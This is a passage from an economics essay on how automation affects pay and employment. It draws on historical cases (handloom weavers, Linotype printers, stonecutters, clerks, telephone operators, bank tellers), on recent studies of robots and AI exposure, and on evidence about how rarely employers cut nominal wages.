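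Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, provides a stricter test using German manufacturing plants. Workers received an average of 79 cents of the last euro they brought in for their plant. Byambasuren tested whether this share fell in districts whose industries were adopting more robots between 1998 and 2018, and predicted robot use from its growth in six other European countries to avoid confusing the effect of robots with local conditions. The average effect was close to zero. Employers seemed to gain power over routine workers in eastern districts with weak unions, but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for similarities between districts with the same industries. For workers in non-routine office and professional jobs, the estimates suggested that employers lost power, but these were also not significant.

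Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were strong, while Byambasuren found a larger effect where they were weak. Both could be right, because a union creates rents that workers can lose but also helps defend those rents.

The best evidence on skilled office work comes from an experiment on employers' plans. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers and showed a random selection of them expert estimates of how much of their profession's work computers could already do. For tax clerks, the estimate was 100 percent. Employers who saw the figures for all four tax occupations raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. They expected higher revenue and profits as a result, but almost no extra pay growth for staff, although clerks had been hard to find for years. Their hiring plans and the number of vacancies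 they advertised did not change.

The formula predicts this when software raises V and F together. This is evidence that employers expect to keep the gains, but not that they expect to cut pay.

Workers may also ask for less pay. In a survey reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), people who felt more threatened by AI said they would accept lower pay. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived threat was associated with a minimum acceptable pay 2 to 4 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and people with poor job prospects may both fear AI more and expect lower pay.

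Based on the evidence so far, the threat of automation probably holds back some raises, but nobody has shown that a threat employers don't carry out cuts pay by as much as the 20 percent in the tax specialist example.

### Workers who control a bottleneck

The same formula can raise pay sharply. Suppose software lets the tax specialist serve twice as many clients and bring in $400,000, but the law requires the specialist's signature on every return and the firm has nobody else who can sign. The firm's fallback is still zero, so the specialist's pay rises from $150,000 to $250,000.

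The gain depends on the specialist being hard to replace. If plenty of people with the same licence would do the job for $110,000, the firm's fallback is $290,000 and the specialist earns only $105,000. Workers can also create a bottleneck by acting together, as the printers' union did when it won control of typesetting machines.

Film and television writers used this kind of power in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America went on strike and made generative AI a central issue. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the agreement protected writers' credit and work while letting them choose to use AI. The agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts. Such agreements still cover only a minority of workers.

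Workers may be able to get a share of the gains from AI without striking. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI and employee pay in the UK* describes a study of more than 2,000 employers and 5,400 workers in which AI adoption was associated with higher pay, especially for less qualified staff. The gains were more evenly spread where employees had a say in pay negotiations. However, firms that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, so consultation may not be the reason the gains were more evenly spread.

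Scarce skills can give workers bargaining power for a while. Azar and colleagues found that workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than similar workers who didn't. But starting pay was lower where a larger share of the workforce listed such skills.

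## What happened to craft workers when machines took part of their trade?

British cotton weavers in the early 1800s and American printers in the 1890s both worked in industries with fast-growing sales where machines took over much of the labour. The weavers lost about three-quarters of their real pay within a generation, while the printers kept their daily pay and worked a shorter day.

### Cheap yarn and the golden age of weaving

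Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours with the machines of about 1795.

Each yard of cloth still took about as much weaving as before, but yarn had become cheap, so customers bought far more cloth and manufacturers needed more weavers. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13.

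Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Pay rose too. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen estimates later earnings by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of a standard piece of cloth. Between 1793 and 1817, a good male weaver earned on average about a third more than a labourer, which was 93 percent more than he would have earned at the 1768 ratio.

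Hand spinners, mostly women working in their cottages, lost their work. Allen argues that their high pay had encouraged inventors to mechanise spinning. Humphries and Schneider (2019) dispute this in *Wages at the Wheel*, using their own series of spinners' wages.

Almost anybody could become a weaver, because the trade was easy to learn, it needed little equipment, and whole families did it at home. Former spinners and farm labourers took it up, and according to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, farmers had to raise wages to get enough workers. For about two decades demand grew faster than the number of weavers, so pay could rise despite the newcomers.

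### Pay fell before the power loom had taken much work

The next table follows the weavers from around the peak of their earnings. Pay is in old pence, twelve to the shilling.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton cloth woven by power | Weekly pay (pence) | Real weekly pay (1806 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 164,000 | almost none | about 320 | about 150 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | almost none | 240 | 100 |
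| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | 99 | about 38 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) | lower still |

Most of the figures for weavers and pay come from series that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910. The pay for 1801 is an average for 1797–1804 from evidence to a parliamentary committee, so it is less comparable with the rest. Real pay in 1820 is calculated by assuming that prices rose by 10 percent after 1806. Real pay in 1801 is calculated from Acemoglu and Johnson's estimate that by 1820 weavers earned about a quarter of what they had earned in the golden age. Historians still disagree about prices in this period, but real pay fell a lot by either of the two leading price indices.

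The parliamentary committee also calculated how much food weekly pay could buy. A week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six had about 47 shillings a week left after rent and loom repairs in 1814, 18 shillings in 1820 and 9 shillings in 1830.

Handloom weavers' money pay fell between 1806 and 1830, and about 85 percent of the fall had happened by 1820. That year, power looms wove a tenth of the cloth, factories employed about 11,000 weavers, and the number of handloom weavers was still at its peak. So power looms can't have caused most of the fall by taking the weavers' work.

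Allen gives power looms a larger role. He treats the years up to 1817 as the golden age, dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s, and blames the cheaper cloth the looms made. His dates differ from Wood's partly because his 93 percent is a 25-year average, which hides any decline within that period, and because he calculates the pay of a good weaver working full time. Wood's earlier date for the decline is probably more accurate for the occupation as a whole.

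Average pay in the occupation fell, and so did pay for the same work. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece. The rate for one type of muslin in Bolton clearly fell after 1800, so an experienced weaver making the same cloth as before earned less for each piece.

Newcomers explain part of the fall in weavers' pay, though probably not all of it. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers grew by 30 percent while their pay fell by 59 percent. If newcomers had been the only cause, the elasticity of demand for weavers would have to have been about 0.3, which is very low for an industry that was selling so much more cloth. Several other factors also pushed pay down.

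The end of the Napoleonic Wars seems to have been one cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. A weaving family in Colne earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 27 shillings in 1816, when Britain had only a few thousand power looms.

Weavers also responded to lower rates by weaving more. Accounts of the golden age describe a four-day week, while weavers in the 1830s worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. In the pay formula, these extra hours deepen a pay cut.

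Weavers also had little bargaining power. The law prevented workers from bargaining together, and fewer than one British man in ten could vote. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum rate of pay and did not get it, although a witness said in 1808 that most of the leading manufacturers in Bolton wanted one too.

By 1820 cotton factory workers earned 25 percent more than handloom weavers, yet the weavers stayed in their trade. The historian David Landes attributed this to their "obstinacy and tenacity", since they valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the shortage of other jobs. Spinning was already mechanized, cotton factories were growing too slowly to take in many weavers, and no other industry was booming.

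In 1827 the parliamentary Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, blamed distress in the weaving districts on both the power loom and the "disproportion between the demand and the supply of labour" that it found in many parts of the country. That seems about right for the 1820s, but before 1820 the oversupply of labour mattered much more than the power loom.

### How the power loom ended the trade

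The first commercially successful power loom, patented by William Horrocks in 1802, was slower than a good handloom weaver. Averaged over the working day, it passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with the weaver's 65. It could compete because mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, the operators were women who earned less than handloom weavers, and another new machine saved the operators the time that handloom weavers spent preparing yarn.

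Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to run to compete with hand weavers. When weavers' pay was high, a piece of standard cloth sold for about 300 pence, and a power loom could match that price at 33 shuttle passes a minute. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed inventors didn't reach until around 1820. High pay therefore brought the machine forward by nearly two decades. Employers today likewise have the most to gain from automating jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere.

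Low pay slowed the switch to machines. Power looms could weave linen after a minor modification, yet linen weavers in Ulster still worked by hand in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. Manufacturers there turned to power looms only in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration during the Famine had pushed wages up. In Lancashire too, falling pay probably helped keep more than 200,000 people at their handlooms into the early 1830s.

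Scholars disagree about when power looms became clearly cheaper than hand weaving. Nick von Tunzelmann concluded that hand weaving of one kind of cloth was still competitive in the mid-1830s and stopped being so only when better steam engines cut the cost of power in the 1840s. John Lyons objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed each factory weaver ran one loom, when they ran two. Allen sides with Lyons and finds that power looms in the mid-1830s were fast enough to be cheaper under either assumption.

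Estimates of the power loom's advantage over the handloom differ even more. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Landes's figure that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. At the speeds Allen gives, an operator with two 1822 power looms produced about 2.3 times as much an hour as a good handloom weaver.

Handloom weavers' jobs eventually disappeared. Weaving was close to a single task, so once a machine did it well, weavers had little else to concentrate on. Their number fell from 188,000 in 1835 to about 60,000 in 1845 and 10,000 in 1860. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 452,000 in 1862, so the industry as a whole still grew during the long expansion before people had enough cloth. But much of the new weaving work went to women, who earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, a little over half of what a handloom weaver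 had earned in 1806.

### A machine that still needed a printer

In 1887 printers still set type much as they had four centuries earlier, picking each metal letter from a case by hand. With the Linotype, an operator typed at a keyboard and the machine cast a whole line at once. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, studied its arrival in the United States and Canada. A hand compositor set at most about 1,000 ems (the printers' unit of typesetting) an hour, and a Linotype operator set between 4,000 and 6,000, so the machine removed at least three-quarters of the labour of setting ordinary text. People still had to lay out advertisements, assemble pages and read proofs.

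By January 1904 about 7,500 typesetting machines were running. Barnett estimated that each did the work of four people, that many ran for more than one shift, and that operators worked eight hours a day instead of ten. The machines did work that would have needed 36,000 hand compositors.

In 15 New York printing offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968. This was a serious cut of 36 percent, but it came to fewer than two jobs for each machine. The loss was not larger because employers had put existing staff on the keyboards and the operators were still slow.

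Newspapers quickly found uses for the cheaper typesetting that Linotype machines made possible. Many had filled space with ready-made printing plates because setting their own text cost too much, and they now stopped using them. Editors threw out finished text more freely. After about 1897, competing publishers enlarged their papers and prices fell in book printing. The extra work more than made up for the labour saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900 the newspapers that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before.

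The years in between were hard, partly because the machine spread during a depression. Many printers had no work between 1894 and 1896. Older compositors who couldn't reach the required speed fared worst, and some moved to small towns that had no machines or left printing.

In Melbourne, the Linotype also arrived during a depression. The newspaper *The Age* cut its composing staff from 120 to 44, according to the Old Treasury Building museum, but the operators who stayed were very well paid.

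### What the union did, and what the machine did

The International Typographical Union, the printers' union, decided early not to fight the Linotype. From 1889 it insisted that only trained printers operate the machines. Local branches negotiated lower pay rates, called "learners' scales", so that employers could afford to retrain their own staff, and some branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. For years, apprentices were hardly allowed to use the machines, which kept the jobs for compositors who would otherwise have lost their work.

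The union also discouraged members from competing with the machine on price. Its president, William Prescott, warned in the mid-1890s that this would require pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, at which point printers would do better in unskilled work. Handloom weavers had taken cuts of about that size. Some displaced compositors still formed partnerships that set type for publishers below the union rate.

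Barnett compared union pay in the ten largest US cities. In 1891, hand compositors on day work earned an average of about 40 cents an hour, assuming they set 1,000 ems an hour. Machine operators in 1904 earned about 49 cents an hour, but the working day had shrunk from ten hours to eight, so daily pay was almost the same. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Many operators earned more than the union minimum, and their work was steadier, but they found it more exhausting.

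Barnett doubts union leaders' claim that the union won printers the Linotype jobs, and most of the evidence supports him. Several employers tried running Linotypes with unskilled labour and gave up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, also hired printers, as did offices abroad. An operator's output depended directly on skill. Operators still needed nearly everything a compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the case, and they had to apply it faster.

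In the terms of Autor and Thompson's model, the Linotype took over the laborious part of the job and left the part that required expertise, so the work stayed with printers and few newcomers entered the trade. Women made up about 15 percent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only about 5 percent of machine operators in 1904. The union got existing printers trained, secured a shorter day, and limited the number of learners.

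### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

Barnett's account of stonecutters shows how much growing demand had helped the printers. Around 1900 American builders began to use power planers, which smoothed blocks of building stone and cut simple mouldings. An average planer did the work of seven or eight stonecutters, and by about 1915 there were roughly 1,000 planers. Stonecutters still did the small pieces and whatever the planer couldn't do.

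Stone became cheaper, as print had. The price of a cubic foot of Indiana limestone, set in place in Chicago, fell from $1.85 in the late 1880s to about $1.13 in 1913. But builders were switching to concrete and terra cotta, and the United States probably produced less exterior building stone in 1915 than in 1900. Stone would have lost even more business to other materials without the price cuts. Because there was no extra work to make up for the labor saved, planers and other new tools had pushed about half of the country's 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters out of the trade by 1915.

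Labourers without craft training ran the stone planers and learned on the job. The stonecutters' national union mostly tried to keep the machines out until 1902, when it demanded that its own members operate them. By then, employers already had experienced operators. Chicago's stonecutters, who had an independent union, stopped every planer in the city in June 1899, but the machines were running again after a building strike in 1900.

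The national stonecutters' union banned shipments of machine-cut stone into cities without planers. Its branches near the quarries kept finishing this stone because their members needed the work, and the union dropped the ban in 1908. Where a branch limited the hours a planer could run, contractors bought more planers. The St. Louis branch, however, kept planers out until 1915 with help from the city's other building unions.

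Mechanization went further in bottle making than in typesetting. The Owens machine, which came into use in 1904, made bottles automatically. Unlike typesetters, who could move to keyboard machines, skilled blowers had no comparable job to move to. *The Passing of the Glass Blower* (Wheeler, 1911) describes growing numbers of blowers ending up in unskilled work. Wheeler was making a political case in a socialist magazine, but Barnett also used bottle machines as an example of machinery displacing skill.

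### A government study of hand and machine work

Printers, stonecutters and weavers are only three trades, and historians remember them partly because they organised and protested. The Hand and Machine Labor study, which the US Department of Labor carried out in the mid-1890s and published in 1899, gives a broader picture. Its investigators compared hand and machine manufacturing methods task by task. The data were so complicated that nobody analysed them systematically until Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) used them to follow tasks from one method to the other in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

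*'Mechanization Takes Command'* (2020) reports that machine methods cut the time needed to complete production tasks by 85 percent. That figure covers everything that changed in the move from the artisan's shop to the factory, including how owners divided up the work as well as steam power. After a cut that large, customers have to buy 6.7 times as much for the industry to need as many hours of work as before.

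Factories also replaced craft workers with semi-skilled operatives, unskilled workers and a smaller number of mechanics who maintained the machines. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) used statistical methods designed to separate cause from coincidence and found that steam and other inanimate power reduced the skill that manufacturing required.

An artisan who made a whole product had to know every step. Once a factory split the work into narrow tasks and used powered machinery for some of them, a newcomer needed to learn only one. Newcomers could then do the work even if no single machine had taken over the hardest part of the craft. This probably describes more 19th-century workplaces than the Linotype example does. The study recorded how factories made things but did not follow the craft workers they replaced, so it can't show what those workers earned afterwards.

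## What happened to office workers' pay as their work was mechanised?

In 1890, ordinary office workers in the United States, whose jobs generally required a high school diploma, earned almost twice as much as factory production workers. By the late 1920s, they earned only about one and a half times as much, Goldin and Katz found in *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (1995). Over the same years, typewriters and adding machines spread through offices, high schools produced far more graduates, and the number of clerks multiplied.

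### More clerks and a smaller premium

Katz and Margo (2013), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found evidence that demand for white-collar workers had been outgrowing supply since well before the Civil War. Office jobs then grew quickly. Between 1890 and 1930, women's clerical employment grew five times as fast as their manufacturing employment, according to *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations*. Women's share of office workers rose from a fifth to half over the same period.

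Because women earned less than men, clerks' average pay would have fallen even if no individual had taken a cut. *Decreasing (and then Increasing) Inequality in America* (Goldin and Katz, 1999) therefore compares clerks with manufacturing production workers of the same sex. In the table, 2.07 means that clerks earned 2.07 times as much as those production workers.

| Year | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
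| 1895 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| 1914 | 2.07 | 1.70 |
| 1919 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| 1923 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 1929 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
| 1939 | 1.56 | 1.15 |

The pay premium of clerks over production workers hardly moved for two decades, then fell by more than a quarter in five years and never recovered. It fell again in the 1940s. By 1959, on a slightly different measure, male clerks earned only 2 percent more than male production workers, and female clerks 13 percent more than female production workers.

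Clerks' pay fell relative to production workers' pay between 1914 and 1929. If production workers' real pay rose by 36 percent over that period, female clerks' real pay stayed the same. For male clerks' real pay to stay the same, production workers' real pay had to rise by 50 percent. These comparisons use averages, so they can't show what happened to people who were already clerks in 1914.

### Schools, machines and the war

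Office machines changed the mix of jobs. Operators of comptometers (key-driven adding machines) replaced bookkeepers who worked by hand. Typists and junior clerks became more numerous, while high-ranking secretaries became less common. Goldin and Katz argue that the machines let employers hire ordinary high school graduates for work that had once required exceptionally able people. In terms of Autor and Thompson's model, the machines took over some of the harder tasks, which let more people enter the occupation.

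If machines had been the main cause, though, the premium should have started falling sooner. Offices already employed typists in 1895, and the premium was no lower in 1914. Bookkeepers should also have lost the most, since adding machines did so much of their work. Male bookkeepers' pay fell 30 percent relative to production workers' pay between 1895 and 1926, but female bookkeepers' relative pay rose 10 percent. Goldin and Katz found that clerical pay fell even in jobs that the new machines had barely changed.

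The spread of schooling is a more likely explanation. The supply of high school graduates, relative to people without a diploma, grew by 16 percent between 1890 and 1910, by 40 percent in the 1910s and by 50 percent in the 1920s. Lower immigration, which reduced the number of less educated workers, accounts for only an eighth of the change.

The relative supply of graduates slightly more than doubled between 1910 and 1930. By a rough calculation, that would have lowered clerks' relative pay by about 31 percent, which is close to the actual fall. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of about 2, the figure that Böhm and colleagues used for German occupations. But the growth in supply during the 1910s would have lowered relative pay by only about 15 percent, and it had already fallen by 26 to 29 percent by 1919. Employers' demand for clerks was also growing, which should have made the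 fall smaller.

The First World War probably explains much of the speed at which office workers' relative pay fell. Factories needed manual workers, prices rose fast and unions grew stronger, so manual pay rose faster than salaries. University professors' relative pay also fell, although their teaching had not been mechanised. At a group of public universities, full professors earned 3.6 times as much as the average manufacturing employee in 1914, 2.1 times as much in 1920 and 2.8 times as much in 1929. Their relative pay fell by 22 percent over the fifteen years, close to the 26 percent fall for female clerks.

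The pay gap between American office and manual workers stayed small after the First World War, although wartime changes in pay often fade and unions lost much of their power soon afterwards. Britain fought the same war but did not guarantee free secondary schooling for all until 1944, and its white-collar workers kept their pre-war pay advantage over manual workers until at least the late 1930s. Goldin and Katz conclude that the war may have determined when the American gap narrowed, and that the supply of high-school graduates then kept it small. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, but the war alone doesn't easily explain why they differed.

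Machines may account for part of what remains. For a young American man, each year of high school added about 11 to 13 percent to pay in 1914 (an estimate based on an Iowa census) and still about 10 percent in 1939. Graduates kept most of their advantage up to 1939, while male clerks' premium over production workers shrank from 70 percent to 15 percent. Some skill particular to office work had become less scarce, as would happen if machines let ordinary clerks do the work well enough.

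### Telephone operators lose the main task

Clerks still had plenty to do because each machine took over only part of office work, but telephone operators lost the task that filled most of their day, which was connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and the job paid better than factory work.

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, was slow to replace its telephone operators. Working mechanical switches, which let callers connect themselves by turning a dial, existed by the early 1890s, but the company began recommending them only in 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators once made up over half of its workforce and that replacing them took nearly a century. The growth of the network finally forced the change.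 Every new subscriber added possible connections to all the others, so large cities needed ever more operators.

The switch to dial is unusually easy to study because each city changed over on a particular day. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the changes from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population, but much of the timing was haphazard. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

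After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. National employment of operators still rose, because the network was growing and most places had not yet switched. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials.

Dial did little to lower the cost of telephone service, so it could not bring in many extra calls to make up for the lost work. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information requests and emergencies. These harder tasks went to more experienced women. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940. Accounting clerks similarly lost their simple tasks, and their pay rose. Whether the remaining operators also earned more is unclear, because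 the census did not ask about income until 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers matched their records using family trees that descendants and genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

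Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were less likely to still be operators and less likely to have a job at all. Those who worked were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some had found other work in the telephone industry, while older women were especially likely to have stopped working. Many women would have left paid work as they got older anyway, which made the average loss smaller. Those who had hoped to make a career of operating had few comparable jobs to move to.

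The next cohort of young women did much better. They were as likely to have a job as similar women in cities without dial service. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. More also worked in restaurants and other food service, which paid less. Local pay for young women does not seem to have fallen much, though the wage data are sparse. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross read this as a sign that firms found new uses for the capable young workers available.

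That recovery needed employers looking for such workers. In cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses seem to have outweighed new openings.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are probably the best-known example of an occupation that survived automation. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added many more from the mid-1990s. In 1973 experts predicted that the machines could replace up to 75 percent of tellers.

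The number of bank tellers held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Bessen gathered the numbers from scattered sources for *Toil and Technology* (2015). This happened because cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, and banks opened more branches. Tellers also spent more time selling loans and other products and less time counting cash.

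The average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13, according to *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a post by MX, a company that sells banking technology. Banks would have needed 62 percent more branches to keep every teller employed. The number of urban branches rose by a little over 40 percent between 1988 and 2004, which would have made up for about two-thirds of the lost teller jobs. The rest of the growth in teller jobs must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns.

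Cash machines were only part of the reason banks opened more branches. Governments had also relaxed the rules on opening them, and without that change, cheaper branches might have helped tellers much less.

People who tell this story rarely mention tellers' pay, and there is little good evidence about it. The Financial Brand, a trade publication, puts tellers' hourly rate at $8.85 in 1992 and their hourly pay and benefits at $16.30 in 2013. Prices rose by about two-thirds in that time, so $8.85 in 1992 was worth about $14.70 in 2013. If the 1992 figure excludes benefits, tellers' real hourly pay fell as long as benefits made up more than a tenth of the 2013 figure, which is very likely. If the 1992 figure includes benefits, their real pay and benefits rose by about 11 percent in two decades. Neither result suggests that the work left to tellers had become much more valuable.

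The number of bank branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009, as Keil and Ongena found in *The demise of branch banking* (2024), and banks then closed them faster than ever before. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, describe this as a sharp turn after nearly half a century of expansion. The most likely cause is online and mobile banking. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by taking over one task, which could create work for tellers as long as customers kept coming, but banking apps let customers avoid the branch altogether.

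The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to keep falling. S&P Global reported an earlier projection of a 15.3 percent fall by 2029. New Bearings cites a newer one of a 13 percent fall between 2024 and 2034.

### Two centuries of occupations

The well-known cases of clerks, operators and tellers can mislead. In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of new technology on every occupation in the US census since 1850.

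Liu and colleagues used patents to track new technology. One language model summarised each patent, and another listed the tasks that people in each occupation did in each decade from 1850 to 2010, producing about 84,000 entries. The researchers turned the summaries and tasks into points in space, as Autor and Thompson did with job descriptions, and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two were unusually close. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them, the same two measures that Hampole and colleagues had used for AI.

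Because inventors may target jobs where workers are scarce, the researchers also predicted each occupation's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. Advances in information storage, for example, led to new computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s. Both approaches gave similar results.

An occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher than another's grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. With average exposure held constant, one standard deviation more concentration added 6 to 7 points to growth. Both effects grew over longer periods and levelled off after about fifty years. They are modest compared with the standard deviation of occupations' ten-year growth rates, which is about 75 percent.

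The next table shows which kinds of occupation gained between 1910 and 2020. "Middle-skill manual" means production, construction and transport work.

| Comparison | Actual difference in employment growth (points a year) | Difference that technology predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations over the least educated | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Professionals, managers and technicians over middle-skill manual | 2.1 | 0.9 |
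| Low-skill services over middle-skill manual | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Most female fifth of occupations over the least female | 1.6 | 0.8 |

This evidence suggests that office work benefited from new technology for most of the century. Employment tended to fall throughout the period in occupations where new technology affected manual tasks. Where it affected cognitive tasks, employment rose until about the 1960s and then fell, as computers began to do the work instead of helping people do it. A calculating machine from the early 1900s, for instance, helped with the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, but the accountant still had to prepare them. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent effect on employment.

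The study measures employment rather than pay, and an occupation can gain jobs while its pay falls, as happened to clerks. Liu and colleagues do cite one pay cut, reported in the economist Harry Jerome's 1934 history of mechanisation. The wages of window-glass blowers and gatherers fell by 40 percent after a machine took over their craft. The study's results are weakest between 1880 and 1920, when clerks' pay premium collapsed. Technology may have helped workers more in those years, or the census categories may be too rough to show the effect. The study also can't show whether total employment rose or fell, and neither can the one by Hampole and colleagues.

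Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse the pattern of the 20th century. They assume that AI will mostly take over cognitive tasks that require little experience, much as earlier machines took over manual ones. On that assumption, their model predicts that demand will shift towards occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. This is plausible, because exposed cognitive work has been losing jobs since the 1960s. It is less clear who within an office would lose. Experienced staff may gain from having fewer routine tasks if AI can do only what a beginner does, but that would have to remain true as the models improve.

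## How fast does pay fall, and who bears the loss?

American clerks' pay fell by more than a quarter relative to production workers' pay between 1914 and 1919, while prices were rising fast. Employers rarely cut anyone's nominal salary, so real pay falls faster when inflation is high. When prices rise slowly, real pay can take a decade or two to fall as far as the pay formula predicts. In the meantime, much of the loss falls on people whom employers dismiss or never hire.

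### Why employers rarely cut salaries

*Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) tracks pay from 2008 to 2016 using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. The records list base pay, the rate each person has agreed with the employer, separately from bonuses and overtime. In a typical year, 2.4 percent of people who stayed with their employer took a cut in base pay, about a third had no change, and the rest got a raise. Among salaried staff, the share with a cut was 3.6 percent, and it reached 6.6 percent in the Great Recession.

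Cuts have become even rarer since. *Sticky Wage Norms and the Real Wage Cost of Unexpected Inflation* (Hurst, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) puts the share between 1.5 and 1.7 percent in the years before the pandemic, in the high inflation of 2021–2023 and in 2024–2025. The 2020 recession was an exception: within three months, employers made as many cuts, mostly for high earners, as in the whole Great Recession, according to *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021). Employers soon reversed many of them.

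Elsby and Solon reach a very different figure in *How Prevalent is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, a review of studies that used payroll records and pay slips from several countries. They found that when inflation is low, 15 to 25 percent of people who stay in their jobs typically earn less than the year before. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what counts as pay. When Grigsby and colleagues included bonuses, the share of American job stayers whose pay fell rose from 2.4 to 16 percent.

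Pay cuts are rare, and the usual explanation is that they hurt morale. The economist Truman Bewley concluded from interviews with managers that this is the main reason firms avoid them. Workers who resent a pay cut are still at the firm afterward, while dismissed workers are gone.

Workers may be more willing to accept pay cuts than managers think. In autumn 2018, Davis and Krolikowski surveyed people in Illinois who had just begun to claim unemployment benefits. Microeconomic Insights reports that 61 percent of those who had lost their jobs for good would have taken a 5 percent pay cut to stay another year, and 32 percent would have taken a 25 percent cut. Fewer than 3 percent had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer. People who had earned more than similar workers were the most willing to accept less, as one would expect if their old jobs paid more than they could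 earn elsewhere.

Davis and Krolikowski estimate that pay cuts workers would have accepted could have saved 12 to 23 percent of the permanently lost jobs, depending on the size of the cut. The estimate relies on workers' guesses about what would have changed their employer's mind, and employers may disagree.

### How real pay falls anyway

An employer can reduce real pay without cutting salaries by giving raises smaller than inflation. Suppose someone earns $100,000 and gets a 2 percent raise every year for ten years while prices rise by 4 percent a year. The salary grows to about $121,900, but prices are 48 percent higher, so it buys what about $82,400 bought at the start, a fall of about 18 percent in real pay.

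| Annual raise | Real pay after ten years, 2% inflation | Real pay after ten years, 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18% | −32% |
| 2% | 0 | −18% |
| 3% | +10% | −9% |

Unless employers cut nominal salaries, real pay can't fall faster than prices rise. In the earlier example of a closed profession (ε of 0.2), pay had to fall by 31 percent to clear the surplus. With frozen salaries, that would take almost 19 years at 2 percent inflation and more than nine years at 4 percent.

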